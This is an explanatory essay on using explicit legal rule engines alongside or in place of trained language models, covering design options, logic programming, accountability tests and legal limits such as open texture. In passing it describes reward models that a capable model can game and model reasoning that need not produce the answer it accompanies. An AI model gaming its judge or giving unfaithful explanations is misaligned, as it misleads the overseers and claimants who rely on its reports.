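# Can AI that reasons from explicit legal rules replace or improve on trained language models?

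## The proposal and the four designs it could mean

In computational law, a field between law and computer science, people write legal rules in a form that a computer can apply. Some of them, along with practising lawyers and software companies, now offer the field as a model for artificial intelligence in general. They propose that an AI system should reach its conclusions by applying explicit rules that a person can inspect. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, instead produces text that its training has made probable. The proposal to use explicit rules could mean at least four different systems, and three of the four contain a language model.

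### Language models and rule engines

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In the first stage of training, developers run the network over a very large collection of text and adjust the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The quantity they try to reduce is the loss:

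L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the text, θ is the network's parameters, and p_θ is the probability the network assigned to each token given the tokens before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

The formula contains no term for truth or law. If a text breaks off at "the tenant must give notice of", the model lowers its loss by favouring whatever period similar texts tend to give, which is often the correct one. When a text contains a worked calculation, the model can reliably predict the last line only by getting the sum right. Prediction rewards agreement with the training text, and this produces accuracy to the extent that the text is accurate and the context determines the answer, so it is a little unfair to say that prediction rewards plausibility at the expense of truth.

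Developers then train the model further. One method uses human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning (training that makes highly rewarded outputs more probable) pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores well. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes this kind of reward as noisy, costly and open to gaming, because a capable model can learn to satisfy the judge instead of the standard the judge is meant to apply. The complaint that language models aim to persuade fits this method best. Another method uses tasks with a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests, so how well the answer reads makes no difference. Describing current models as trained only to sound right overlooks this second method.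 The advocates reply that law has had no such checker.

A rule engine is a program that derives conclusions from explicitly written rules and facts. It needs no training and always gives the same result for the same inputs. Heydari and Leowald use the German law on deadlines as an example. Suppose a notice arrives on 31 January 2026 and the recipient has one month to respond. Under the Civil Code, the day of arrival does not count, and the period ends on the same-numbered day of the next month. February has no 31st, so the period ends on the last day of the month, 28 February. If a deadline falls on a Saturday, a Sunday or a public holiday, it moves to the next working day. 28 February 2026 is a Saturday, so the engine returns Monday 2 March, along with a trace, which records the chain of rules and facts that led to that date.

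Some rule engines can also prove that a property holds for every possible input. For example, a programmer can check that no deadline ever falls before the event that triggered it by using an SMT solver (a program, such as Z3, that looks for values that make a logical formula true) to search for a case where one does. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the property holds for all dates. If it finds one, it returns the dates as a counterexample.

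The engine cannot read the letter. Someone has to write the four rules correctly beforehand and then supply the date of arrival. Specialists call this work encoding, whether of a legal text or of the facts of a case. If the encoding is faulty, the engine will consistently derive the wrong date.

### Who makes the proposal, and in what terms

The proposal has several independent advocates and no single founding text. In *Computational Law in the Digital Age*, Jerrold Soh, a law professor at Singapore Management University, traces its history back to Leibniz, who hoped in 1679 that people in dispute would one day sit down and calculate who was right. Soh credits a paper by Love and Genesereth with giving computational law its modern form. For decades the alternative to a rule engine was a human lawyer, and now it is also a language model.

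Lecocq's *AI can write like a lawyer* (2026), an opinion piece for the Swiss financial news site finews, draws the proposal's central contrast between convincing texts and reliable conclusions. It argues that legal AI will win over the profession only when it delivers both. IT Brief Australia's *The real problem in legal AI is not generation* (2026) applies this contrast to case law. The force of a statement in a judgment depends on its relation to the issue before the court, the facts and the result. A model that summarises many judgments can turn a ruling on particular facts into a general rule, or blend a minority opinion into the majority's, and still read well. The article proposes tying every legal proposition to the passage that supports it, so that unsupported ones become visible. It reports that such systems already exist but names none. It also concedes that senior barristers and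 appellate judges often disagree about which rule a case stands for. That disagreement makes it hard to write the rule down.

Wang and Gilpin (2026) argue in *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic* that language models not only invent citations but also systematically draw inferences that go beyond the source text and present them as if they followed from it. They propose a hybrid system ("neuro-symbolic" in the literature) that combines a language model with formal verification.

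The most prominent discussion of the proposal took place on 16 April 2026, at the FutureLaw conference of CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics. In the announcement, Stanford Law School's *Computational Law as a Blueprint for AI Reasoning* (2026), the organisers argued that high scores on standard tests do not necessarily demonstrate genuine reasoning. They asked whether anyone can inspect the knowledge held by AI systems marketed as "reasoning models", and whether these systems' conclusions can carry formal guarantees. Computational law, they said, already offers both wherever the rules exist in explicit form. They granted that lawyers also interpret statutes, apply precedents and draw analogies, and they asked the panel (Molham Aref, Vinay Chaudhri, Patrick McLaughlin, Abhijeet Mohapatra and Marzieh Nabi) which formal tools could give guarantees for that sort of reasoning. They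 wanted an architecture that combines machine learning with formal logic, so the "blueprint" was not a plan to do without language models. CodeX is not a neutral host, since it has been a centre of research on computational law for more than two decades, as Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s FutureLaw Explores What Comes Next as AI Reshapes the Law* (2026) recounts.

Companies that make rule languages put the case more bluntly. In *From Vibes to Verification*, Thomas Gorissen presents L4, a language made by Legalese, the company he co-founded. L4 code resembles ordinary legal drafting. In his sample rule, a person is eligible for benefits if they are a citizen, have been resident for at least five years and are not disqualified. An AI agent can call the rule as a tool, pass it the facts and get back a yes or no with a trace. Gorissen's main argument is about training. He holds that language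 models became good at programming so quickly because a compiler shows at once whether their code works, and that law has had no equivalent. He is partly right. A compiler rejects malformed programs, but checking whether a well-formed program does what its author intended requires tests that someone who knows the intention has to write or approve, and the same will be true of statutes.

The Dutch start-up LemmaBase launched a similar open-source language, Lemma, in August 2026. IO+'s *Dutch startup launches open-source language for reliable AI* (2026) gives the example of a mortgage application in which an AI assistant handles the conversation while Lemma calculates how much the applicant may borrow. Legalese and LemmaBase sell what they recommend. Gorissen says the benefits are observable in practice but gives no measurements, and the launch claims for Lemma included no test results.

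*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a programme called legal alignment, which has a similar name to the proposal but is distinct from it. Legal alignment deals with questions such as which laws AI systems should follow and how to evaluate whether they do. A language model could obey the law without a rule engine, much as most people obey it without writing it out in logic.

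These arguments mix a demand for accuracy, meaning fewer wrong conclusions, with a demand for a guarantee. Heydari and Leowald make the second demand most firmly, writing that law requires provable verification and that high accuracy is not enough. Experiments can settle whether a system with rules makes fewer mistakes than one without, but not whether a very accurate system without a guarantee would be acceptable. Someone who thinks it would be has much less reason to want a rule engine.

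### Four designs

The designs differ in the job they give the rule engine.

| Design | Job of the language model | Job of the rule engine | Statistical training that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | None | Draws every conclusion | None |
| Translation | Turns legal text or facts into formal language | Draws the conclusion | All of it |
| Checking | Gives the answer | Accepts or rejects the answer, or parts of it | All of it |
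| Training signal | Gives the answer or the encoding | Scores attempts during training | Next-token prediction and reinforcement learning, with a new source of reward |

The choice of design is a legal question as well as a technical one. Shanklin and colleagues argue that every architecture builds in assumptions about what legal reasoning is, and that designers should match those assumptions to the setting (abstract in *Shanklin, Novelli, Sartor & Floridi on Legal AI Architectures*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). For example, a system that works well for filing deadlines may work badly for questions about constitutional rights.

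**Replacement** is the only one of the four designs that is strictly an alternative to training language models, and it is the oldest. Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, helped build such a system in the 1980s. According to Mondaq's *Your Next Competitor Isn’t Another Law Firm*, it was a decision tree with more than two million paths, which its builders drew up by questioning a legal expert. Few advocates today want to return to this approach. Gorissen denies aiming to replace AI, and Susskind now sees rules mainly as a source of guardrails for other systems. One reason is the effort of encoding rules. Stanford Law School's *Breakthroughs in LLM Reasoning Show a Path Forward for Neuro-symbolic Legal AI* (2024) describes encoding insurance policies as slow and hard to scale, even in programming languages suited to the job.

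A system that uses only rules could replace language models if it handled the range of questions people now bring to them, at least as accurately and at a price some institution would pay. Success on a single tax form supports only the claim that this form needs no language model. It would count against the design if the cost of encoding rules rose with every new area of law, or if the rules often left questions open, such as whether a company made "reasonable efforts". Soh points out that developers usually leave such questions to the user.

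**Translation.** The language model handles the prose and the rule engine does the deduction. The model may encode the statute, the facts of the case, or both. When Lemma calculates a mortgage limit, the lender can have its rules written and reviewed beforehand, so the model only has to get the applicant's circumstances right. Heydari and Leowald give the model the larger task of writing the rules too, in an extension of Catala, a programming language for legislation. Soh is drawn to this design because people who know both law and programming are rare and expensive. He would also let machine learning supply provisional answers on vague terms while lawyers deliberate.

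The natural comparison is with direct answering, in which the same language model reads the same rules and facts and gives the answer itself. If the hybrid gets more cases right, that is evidence for translation, provided the count includes abstentions, the cases in which the generated program fails to run and the system gives no answer. If the mistakes only move from the reasoning to the encoding, the design gains little and may be worse, since a wrong answer now comes with a valid proof. Heydari and Leowald call the distance between a law and its formal version the specification gap. They maintain that even with this gap their system is strictly better than a language model alone, which can also misread the law and can miscalculate as well. That holds only if translating a rule into code produces no more misreadings than reading it directly, which needs to be tested by experiment.

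**Checking.** The language model answers, and rules decide whether the answer goes out. Soh describes a simple system that compares every citation in a draft with an authoritative list of real cases, which could have caught the fictitious ones that got a lawyer into trouble in the American *Mata* case. Heydari and Leowald propose a more elaborate check for analyses of whether the US Congress may regulate an activity as interstate commerce. In their version of the test for activities with a substantial effect on commerce, the analysis must weigh five factors, including whether the activity is economic and whether its link to commerce is too remote. Their checker confirms that all five appear, in the right order and without contradiction. Precedent has settled whether some activities are "economic", and Heydari and Leowald count growing marijuana for personal medical use among them. Where precedent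 leaves the question open, the language model still has to judge, and the checker will pass a bad judgment if it appears in the right place and doesn't contradict the rest of the analysis.

A checker is worth using if it stops a good share of wrong answers and lets nearly all correct ones through. Both rates have to be known, because a checker that rejects everything also stops every error. The case for this design would be weaker if most serious errors turned out to be ones no rule can detect, such as citing a real case for something it does not establish.

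**Training signal.** This design uses the rule engine during training. Soh models it on AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematical proof. One network translated problems into the formal language Lean and a second searched for proofs. Because a computer can check a Lean proof, the reward needed no human judge. Heydari and Leowald want to do the same with statutes. The language model writes several encodings of the same provision. An encoding gets full marks if it is well formed and passes a set of tests drawn from legal commentary and worked examples, partial credit if it is well formed but fails the tests, and no credit otherwise. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If partial credit is worth half a mark and four attempts score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the best ends up with about +1.4, the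 worst with about −1.4 and the other two with zero. The update makes the best attempt more probable and the worst less probable. This is still statistical training, and the finished model still produces its output token by token.

Heydari and Leowald call the reward non-gameable "in the relevant sense" because the checker rewards only what it can certify. But it certifies only form and test results, so a program that misreads the statute would still pass if the tests missed the error. They also propose translating each program back into prose and comparing it with the source. That comparison depends on the meaning of ordinary language, which no solver can check. It also affects only the size of the reward, while the checker alone determines whether the reward is positive.

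The design would be supported if a model trained this way answered new legal questions better than the same model after an equal amount of ordinary training, preferably including questions that the rule engine cannot score. The case would be much weaker if the model only wrote tidier code, or improved only on the statutes used in training. Heydari and Leowald have not yet benchmarked their architecture, which combines translation, checking and the training signal. A good score for the whole system would not show which part was responsible. To find out, someone would have to test it again with each part removed in turn.

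## What makes reasoning computable and accountable

All four designs use a rule engine for some of the work, and advocates value rule engines because their reasoning is computable and accountable. Of these two properties, only computability has an agreed definition, which is mathematical and exact. Accountability depends partly on the program and partly on the office that runs it and the courts that oversee that office.

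### Formal rules and a procedure that halts

Computational lawyers use "computable" more narrowly than in its loosest sense, which covers everything a computer does, including producing a language model's output. They write the rules in a formal language, in which every sentence has one fixed meaning. They use a procedure that derives what the rules entail (what must be true if the rules and facts are true) and nothing else. They also want a guarantee that the procedure halts, so that every question gets an answer.

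The simplest rules of this kind are Horn clauses, which have the form "A if B and C". *Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming*, by Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues, gives the example of a steam engine with three warning signals. The engine must shut down if it overheats or leaks, and a closed valve together with a loss of pressure means a leak. Signal 1 indicates the closed valve, signal 2 the loss of pressure and signal 3 overheating. The procedure applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. If signals 1 and 2 are on, it adds the closed valve and the pressure loss, then the leak, then the shutdown, and stops.

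The final list is the smallest set of statements that agrees with all the facts and rules, regardless of their order. Any statement not on the list, such as overheating, counts as false. The procedure always stops because the program contains a limited number of statements and every round except the last adds at least one to the list. Krötzsch (2016), in *Expressive Power and Complexity of Datalog*, credits Dowling and Gallier with showing that a computer can do this in linear time, so twice as many rules take about twice as long.

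The steam-engine rules are propositional, meaning that they have no variables, so an agency using rules like these would need a separate copy of each one for every applicant. Datalog, a language for querying databases, adds variables, so that one rule, "X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is an ancestor of Y", applies to everybody. A computer can turn Datalog back into propositional clauses by replacing each variable with every known individual. With N individuals and m variables, a rule has Nᵐ copies. The ancestor rule therefore has a billion copies for a thousand people, though practical systems avoid writing most of them out. For a fixed set of rules, the work grows as a polynomial in the number of facts, but it can grow exponentially if the rules may grow as well. Law mostly fits the polynomial case, since a statute stays the same while it is applied to thousands of cases.

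The guarantee disappears once rules can build new objects out of old ones. From "p holds of a" and "if p holds of x, it holds of f(x)", the procedure derives p(a), p(f(a)), p(f(f(a))) and so on without end. Dantsin and colleagues show that a handful of such rules is enough to define addition and multiplication. The rules can then express any equation in whole numbers, and Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no procedure can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. These rule sets are only semi-decidable. If a conclusion follows, a search will eventually find the proof, but if it does not follow, the search may never end. The same is true of full first-order logic, which allows "or", "not", "for all" and "there is" in any combination. This is a problem for an agency that has to refuse some applications, because to refuse one it has to know that no proof exists.

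Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, works backwards from a question. It looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the question, then tries to prove that rule's conditions from left to right. Dantsin and colleagues call it only an approximation to pure logic programming, because the order of the clauses matters. If a programmer writes the ancestor rule as "X is an ancestor of Y if X is an ancestor of Z and Z is a parent of Y", Prolog can loop forever, applying the same rule again each time it tries to prove the first condition. Datalog can handle the two conditions in either order. Experienced Prolog programmers know how to avoid the loop, but they, rather than the language, must then ensure that the program finishes.

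An SMT solver instead takes formulas that combine logic with arithmetic and looks for values that make them all true at once. If such values exist, the formulas are satisfiable. To test whether some rules entail a conclusion, a programmer adds the conclusion's negation to the rules and runs the solver. A result of "unsatisfiable" means that the conclusion follows from the rules without exception. The solver can then also return an unsatisfiable core, a small group of formulas that already conflict. The solver is sure to finish when the arithmetic is limited to sums and comparisons. Matiyasevich's theorem applies again when the formulas multiply unknown whole numbers, and the solver may stop and return "unknown".

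All of these guarantees depend on someone having already decided whether each condition holds. Words such as "reasonable" are vague, a quality lawyers call open texture. According to Law School Policy Review's *LSPR's Blog Symposium on “Rules as Code”* (2025), Love and Genesereth recommend computational law for settings where people can control this vagueness.

### A benefit rule applied to two claimants

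Krötzsch points out that in plain Datalog, adding facts never removes a conclusion. In law, a new fact often does, because it can trigger an exception. Rule languages for law therefore need a way to write "unless".

Suppose a Heating Allowance Act has three sections. Section 1 gives the allowance to anyone whose monthly income is 1,500 or less. Section 2 excludes full-time students. Section 3 lifts the exclusion for students who care for a child. In Prolog, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `\+` means "there is no proof that".

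```
entitled(P) :- income(P, I), I =< 1500, \+ excluded(P).   % s. 1
excluded(P) :- full_time_student(P), \+ exempt(P).        % s. 2
exempt(P)   :- cares_for_child(P).                        % s. 3

income(ana, 1400).  full_time_student(ana).  cares_for_child(ana).
income(ben, 900).   full_time_student(ben).
```

A lightly edited trace for the two claimants looks like this:

```
entitled(ana)?
   income 1400, limit 1500: met                 s. 1
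   excluded(ana)?
      full_time_student(ana): fact              s. 2
      exempt(ana)?
         cares_for_child(ana): fact             s. 3
      exempt(ana): proved
   excluded(ana): not proved
entitled(ana): PROVED

entitled(ben)?
   income 900, limit 1500: met                  s. 1
   excluded(ben)?
      full_time_student(ben): fact              s. 2
      exempt(ben)?
         cares_for_child(ben): no such fact     s. 3
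      exempt(ben): not proved
   excluded(ben): proved
entitled(ben): NOT PROVED
```

Ben loses because a fact is missing. If he has a daughter but the application form had no box for her, the program still refuses him and produces this same trace. Hybrid systems carry the same risk. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tests a pipeline on tax law in which a language model turns the description of a case into Prolog facts. Prolog then applies handwritten rules to these facts to answer a query, such as how much tax Alice owes for 2015. If the model in such a system overlooks the sentence about the daughter, Prolog treats the missing fact as false.

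The three clauses form layers, so the program can determine who is exempt first, then who is excluded, and then who is entitled. Logicians call such a program stratified, and Dantsin and colleagues report that adding "unless" in this way keeps Datalog in the same broad classes of computational difficulty. Circular exceptions can leave the outcome unsettled. Their example has two rules, "sleep unless work" and "work unless sleep", which allow two outcomes and no basis for choosing between them. Two benefits, each payable unless the claimant receives the other, would have the same defect. For programs with such circles, even deciding whether a consistent outcome exists is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. A drafter can at least find the circles automatically before the bill passes.

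The code also departs from the Act by adding the condition "not excluded" to the clause for section 1. Kowalski and Sadri's method in *Logic programs with exceptions* lets the programmer write general rules and exceptions separately, as a legislature does, then automatically converts them into clauses like this one. They find the separate version more natural and the converted one easier to run.

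### Priorities, permissions and broken duties

Defeasible logic keeps the separate version and runs it directly. Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, describes its parts. Alongside facts and strict rules it has defeasible rules, which hold unless something defeats them, and a superiority relation that ranks competing rules. It also has defeaters, which can block a conclusion but never establish one. For example, that an animal is heavy is a reason to doubt that it flies, but no proof that it doesn't. The Heating Allowance Act becomes:

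```
r1: low_income                           =>  entitled
r2: student                              =>  not entitled
r3: low_income, student, cares_for_child =>  entitled
r2 > r1,  r3 > r2
```

The logic accepts a conclusion if some applicable rule supports it, no strict proof of the opposite exists, and every rule for the opposite either does not apply or loses to a stronger applicable rule. For Ana, r3 defeats r2. For Ben, r2 defeats r1 and r3 does not apply, so the logic proves that he is not entitled, whereas Prolog only failed to prove that he was entitled. Without the ranking r2 > r1, the logic would draw neither conclusion about Ben, and the drafter would know that the Act did not resolve the conflict. A small coding error can still produce wrong results. For example, if the programmer leaves `low_income` out of r3, a student with a child gets the allowance at any income.

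Rules on the same side can also combine to defeat opposing rules. If two rules each outrank a different opposing rule, their shared conclusion holds even if neither outranks both. Maher proves that all this reasoning takes only linear time in the propositional case, while most comparable logics for reasoning with exceptions are intractable.

Much of law concerns what people must or may do, which is the subject of deontic logic. Duties that arise from the breach of another duty have given it trouble since Roderick Chisholm published an example in 1963. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. With O for "it ought to be that", the obvious formalisation is:

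O(go), O(go → tell), ¬go → O(¬tell), ¬go

The first two formulas give O(tell) and the last two give O(¬tell), which standard deontic logic treats as a contradiction even though the story is consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, other formalisations in many such systems either produce contradictions too or break another plausible condition, such as the independence of the four sentences.

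*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) adds duties and permissions to defeasible logic while keeping computation in linear time. It distinguishes weak permission, which covers whatever no rule forbids, from strong permission, which a rule grants expressly. For example, U-turns may be banned at traffic lights except where a sign permits them. If a programmer writes the exception as a rule for turning that overrides the ban, the program concludes that drivers who see the sign must make a U-turn. A rule for strong permission lifts the ban without creating that obligation.

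Governatori and colleagues represent broken duties with a chain, written a ⊗ b, which means do a, and if you fail to, do b. In one example, an invoice requires payment within seven days, then payment with 5% interest if that deadline is missed, then payment with 10% interest if that fails too. If these were three separate rules, a customer who finally paid with 10% interest would have broken two of them. Under the chain, the customer has complied, though less than ideally, and Governatori and colleagues think this is the right legal result. That may be right for an invoice, but they encode a section of Australia's consumer credit law the same way, with a ban on giving credit without a licence followed by a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. An unlicensed lender who pays the penalty has then complied too, which is a strange reading of "must not" in a section that also provides for two years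 in prison. The logic can represent the provisions as a chain or as separate rules, so a lawyer has to choose between them.

### Five tests of accountability

The organisers of the Stanford Law School panel wrote that the legal system demands accountability well beyond plausible text, but they did not define accountability. One way to define it is as a set of tests that a system can pass or fail.

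| Test | What Ben's trace provides | What an institution has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| The same input gives the same output | A result that anyone can reproduce | The same questions put to every claimant |
| Each step cites a provision | Section numbers, if the programmer attached them | A lawyer who has compared each clause with its section |
| The version of the law has a date | Nothing, unless the rules carry dates | An archive of old versions and prompt updates |
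| The person affected can contest a fact or a rule | The exact line to dispute | Notice, a hearing and the power to change the result |
| Someone answers for errors | Evidence of where the error lies | A responsible official and a remedy |

Much of this work has nothing to do with logic, as a food benefits case from San Diego County shows. In June 2020 the county gave notice that it would stop the benefits of a man who lived alone. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) reprint the hearing decision in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*. The man earned $728.11 a month at a shop and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits. The total of $2,678.41 was above the limit of $1,354, and the decision cites the section that sets the limit and states the period when that figure applied. He agreed with the amounts but said someone had told him unemployment benefits would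 not count. The decision cites the regulation that counts them. A rule engine could have supplied the sums and the citations, but it could not have kept his benefits running until the decision, as the county did, or listened to his account of what he had been told.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, calls a decision contestable when the person affected can examine the reasoning behind it and challenge the decision on a specific point. Ben can easily do this with his trace by disputing the last condition and producing a birth certificate. Leonelli considers the institutional questions of who may change the rules, and on what authority, as important as the technical design.

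A language model does better on some of these tests than its critics say. Developers usually set it to pick tokens partly at random, but they can turn the randomness off. With fixed parameters, it can then in principle repeat its answers exactly, though a slight rewording of the question may still change the answer. It can also cite sections and dates, but someone has to check that they exist.

The deeper difference is faithfulness, which means that the stated reasoning produced the answer. A rule engine's trace is faithful. If someone removes the fact that Ana cares for a child, the engine no longer finds her entitled. A language model writes both its reasoning and its answer by predicting tokens. The reasoning can influence the answer that follows it, but the answer need not depend on it. A model might refuse Ben because refusals often follow the word "student" in its training text, and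 still write a correct-looking analysis of section 2. Only measurement can show how often this happens, including when models reason in formal notation.

Explanations that a second program constructs afterwards have a similar weakness. Leonelli argues that someone who challenges such an explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, and that small changes in the input can produce a very different explanation for the same result. Leonelli proposes a Bayesian network rather than a rule engine as the remedy. The network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, would sit between the language model and the decision. If Leonelli is right, people could inspect and contest reasoning that isn't deductive. The proposal is still a research agenda, and Leonelli says the problem of translating ordinary language into the network's variables is unsolved.

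Translation also limits the faithfulness of a hybrid system's trace. The trace accurately records the reasoning from the encoded facts onwards, but not how the language model got those facts from the claimant's letter.

### Checking refusal letters against the statute

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla reprinted the San Diego decision because they were building a checker for such cases. When a California county approves, cuts or ends benefits under CalFresh, the state's food-assistance programme, it must send a notice explaining why. Their system checks only the notice, not the process behind it, which may be a caseworker, a decision tree or a statistical model. Explicit rules in an agency's computer don't help claimants who never see them, and Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla point out that rule-based benefit systems are also opaque to applicants because the regulations are layered and change often.

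The system uses OpenAI's o1, a language model, to translate each provision of the CalFresh regulations into a formula stored with its section number. The model also translates the reasoning in the notice, and other software extracts the facts from the hearing record. For the man in San Diego, the provision becomes a rule that an applicant is not eligible if gross income is above the limit for the household's size. An SMT solver then tests whether the law, the facts, the notice and the outcome can all be true together. If they cannot, the unsatisfiable core identifies the provisions involved in the conflict.

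The test used 50 hearing cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The solver checked each case twice, once as it stood and once with the outcome reversed, so that a notice about excessive income now supported an approval. It gave the expected verdict about 98% of the time, and all its errors concerned students. It did less well at identifying the provision responsible. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and superfluous provisions and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the right provision was consistently among those returned. If so, a score of 0.51 means that only about a third of the provisions returned in income cases were correct.

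These figures come from an easy test. "Your income is too high, so we approve your application" is a mistake that any reader would notice. Notices that harm people are more likely to use the wrong limit or count income that should be excluded, and the test contained no deliberate errors of that sort. It therefore does not support the paper's claim that the method finds violations in explanations that look reasonable to human readers. The worked example contains a doubtful figure of this kind. It puts the man's income limit at $2,082, which the hearing decision gives as the standard for households with a special status called modified categorical eligibility. The ordinary limit was $1,354. His income was over both limits, so the verdict was the same, but the choice of limit would change the verdict for someone with an income of $1,800.

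A satisfiable result shows that the notice does not contradict the law, but not that the law supports the outcome. Suppose a county ends the benefits of someone who earns $1,000. With only the formulas from the worked example, the solver would find no conflict, because the rule has consequences only for people above the limit. Checking the reversed outcome exposes the problem. In the case of the man in San Diego, the reversed outcome contradicts the rule, which proves that the rule required the refusal. It contradicts nothing in the case of the person earning $1,000, so the rule gives no ground for ending the benefits. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla use the reversal to produce test cases, but it would also make a good second check on every real notice. They have not yet tried the system in an agency.

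### What the EU Court of Justice requires of an explanation

Part of the fourth test is already law in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated CK's credit standing as insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that CK's credit score was good.

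The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. A detailed description of every step is not enough either, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, because the information has to be simple enough for people to state their view and contest the decision. Ben's raw trace would therefore probably fail, but a sentence drawn from it might pass: "We refused you because you are a full-time student and our records do not show that you care for a child."

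The Court also suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. A rule engine can do this by running the case again with one fact changed, and for Ben, adding the fact about a child turns the refusal into a grant. A statistical credit model can do the same, so this part of the judgment gives rules no advantage over it. The words "actually applied", which datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* also quotes from the judgment, are harder for a language model to satisfy. They call for a faithful explanation, so a convincing account written afterwards meets them only if it matches what the system did.

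Companies often answer such requests by citing trade secrets. The Court held that a company which does so must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not impose a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved. A vendor would have the same obligation whether its proprietary product was a set of rules or a model.

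## Theoretical limits: vague words, exceptions and precedent

The program that refused Ben a heating allowance relied on the fact that he was a full-time student. If he had suspended his course for a year because of illness, someone would have had to decide whether the term "full-time student" still applied to him, and no rule engine makes that decision by itself. Legal philosophers disagree about how much of law consists of such decisions, and some conclude that law cannot be computed at all.

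### Open texture

The standard example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, observed that the rule plainly covers a car, and asked about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. People could not communicate rules unless general words had some standard instances that nobody doubts. These instances form a core of settled meaning, surrounded by what Hart called a penumbra of cases that share some features with the standard instances and lack others. Deduction cannot decide the cases in the penumbra, so whoever applies the rule has to make a choice and take responsibility for it.

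Hart wrote that "logic is silent on how to classify particulars." It shows only what follows once a word has been interpreted, so he did not blame bad interpretations on too much logic. He imagined a judge who thinks of an ordinary car and picks out three features: it normally runs on land, it can carry a person and it can propel itself. If the judge treats these as the definition of a vehicle, a ban on vehicles in a park keeps out an electric toy car but lets in bicycles and aeroplanes. A programmer could write this definition in one line. A rule engine would apply it without error, and an SMT solver would find nothing wrong because the definition is consistent.

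Formal languages do help when the doubt is between a few distinct readings, unlike the doubt about what counts as a "vehicle". Janeček and Sartor (2026), in *Legal interpretation and AI*, give an example from Layman Allen and Charles Saxon: "Individuals with a degree in law and in computing may apply." The sentence may require both degrees or accept either. A programmer has to write AND or OR, and so will notice the ambiguity before anyone applies.

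The usual reply is to leave the vague word to a person. When John arrives at the park with a racing bike, the program can prompt the official with "Is the device a vehicle?" and reason from the answer. Alternatively, the programmer can add a rule beforehand that every bicycle is a vehicle, so that the official only has to confirm that John has a bicycle. Janeček and Sartor point out that the second method moves the power to interpret the law from the official to the programmer. An official could easily see that a child's small bike is not a vehicle, but would find it much harder to say so once the program contained the general rule. The first method leaves that judgment to the official, but the results may be inconsistent. If the official answers yes for one child and no for another with a similar bike, the program produces two valid traces with opposite results.

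*XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a way to postpone the decision. In its example, the difference between robbery and snatch theft depends on how closely the stolen object adhered to the victim's body, which nobody can measure objectively. The program works out a separate answer for each possible level of adherence. If a photograph shows a gap between the handbag and the victim's waist, a lawyer adds a constraint that removes the levels inconsistent with the photograph. The court can leave the vague question open if all the remaining levels lead to the same verdict, but a person still has to choose if the verdicts differ.

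### Exceptions nobody listed

Asking a person about vague words does not help when the word is clear but the result is absurd. An ambulance that drives into the park to reach someone who has collapsed is clearly a vehicle, so the official would truthfully answer yes and the program would report a violation. *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller's (1958) reply to Hart, gives a harder case, in which some residents want to mount a Second World War truck in perfect working order on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and others, who think it an eyesore, invoke the ban on vehicles.

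Defeasible logic lets a drafter add exceptions for ambulances and memorials without rewriting the ban, but someone has to think of them. The best that a programmer can do about the rest is to add an exception with no content of its own:

```
prohibited(X) :- vehicle(X), \+ exempted_by_official(X).
```

Janeček and Sartor say that an overbroad rule is difficult to put aside unless the system has such a mechanism. The line is simple logic, but it changes the meaning of the program's conclusion from "prohibited" to "prohibited unless an official has objected". Prolog treats a missing fact as false, so the program reaches the same result whether an official saw no reason for an exemption or never looked at the case. The ambulance driver is therefore protected only if someone reviews the result before the fine is issued.

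### Conflicts between sources

Laws also contradict each other. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) sets out the usual ways of resolving these conflicts. A constitution prevails over a statute, and a statute over a decree. Courts normally apply the version of a law in force when the events happened. A special law, such as a consumer protection act, displaces the general law on sales. Defeasible logic can represent all of these rankings with its superiority relation.

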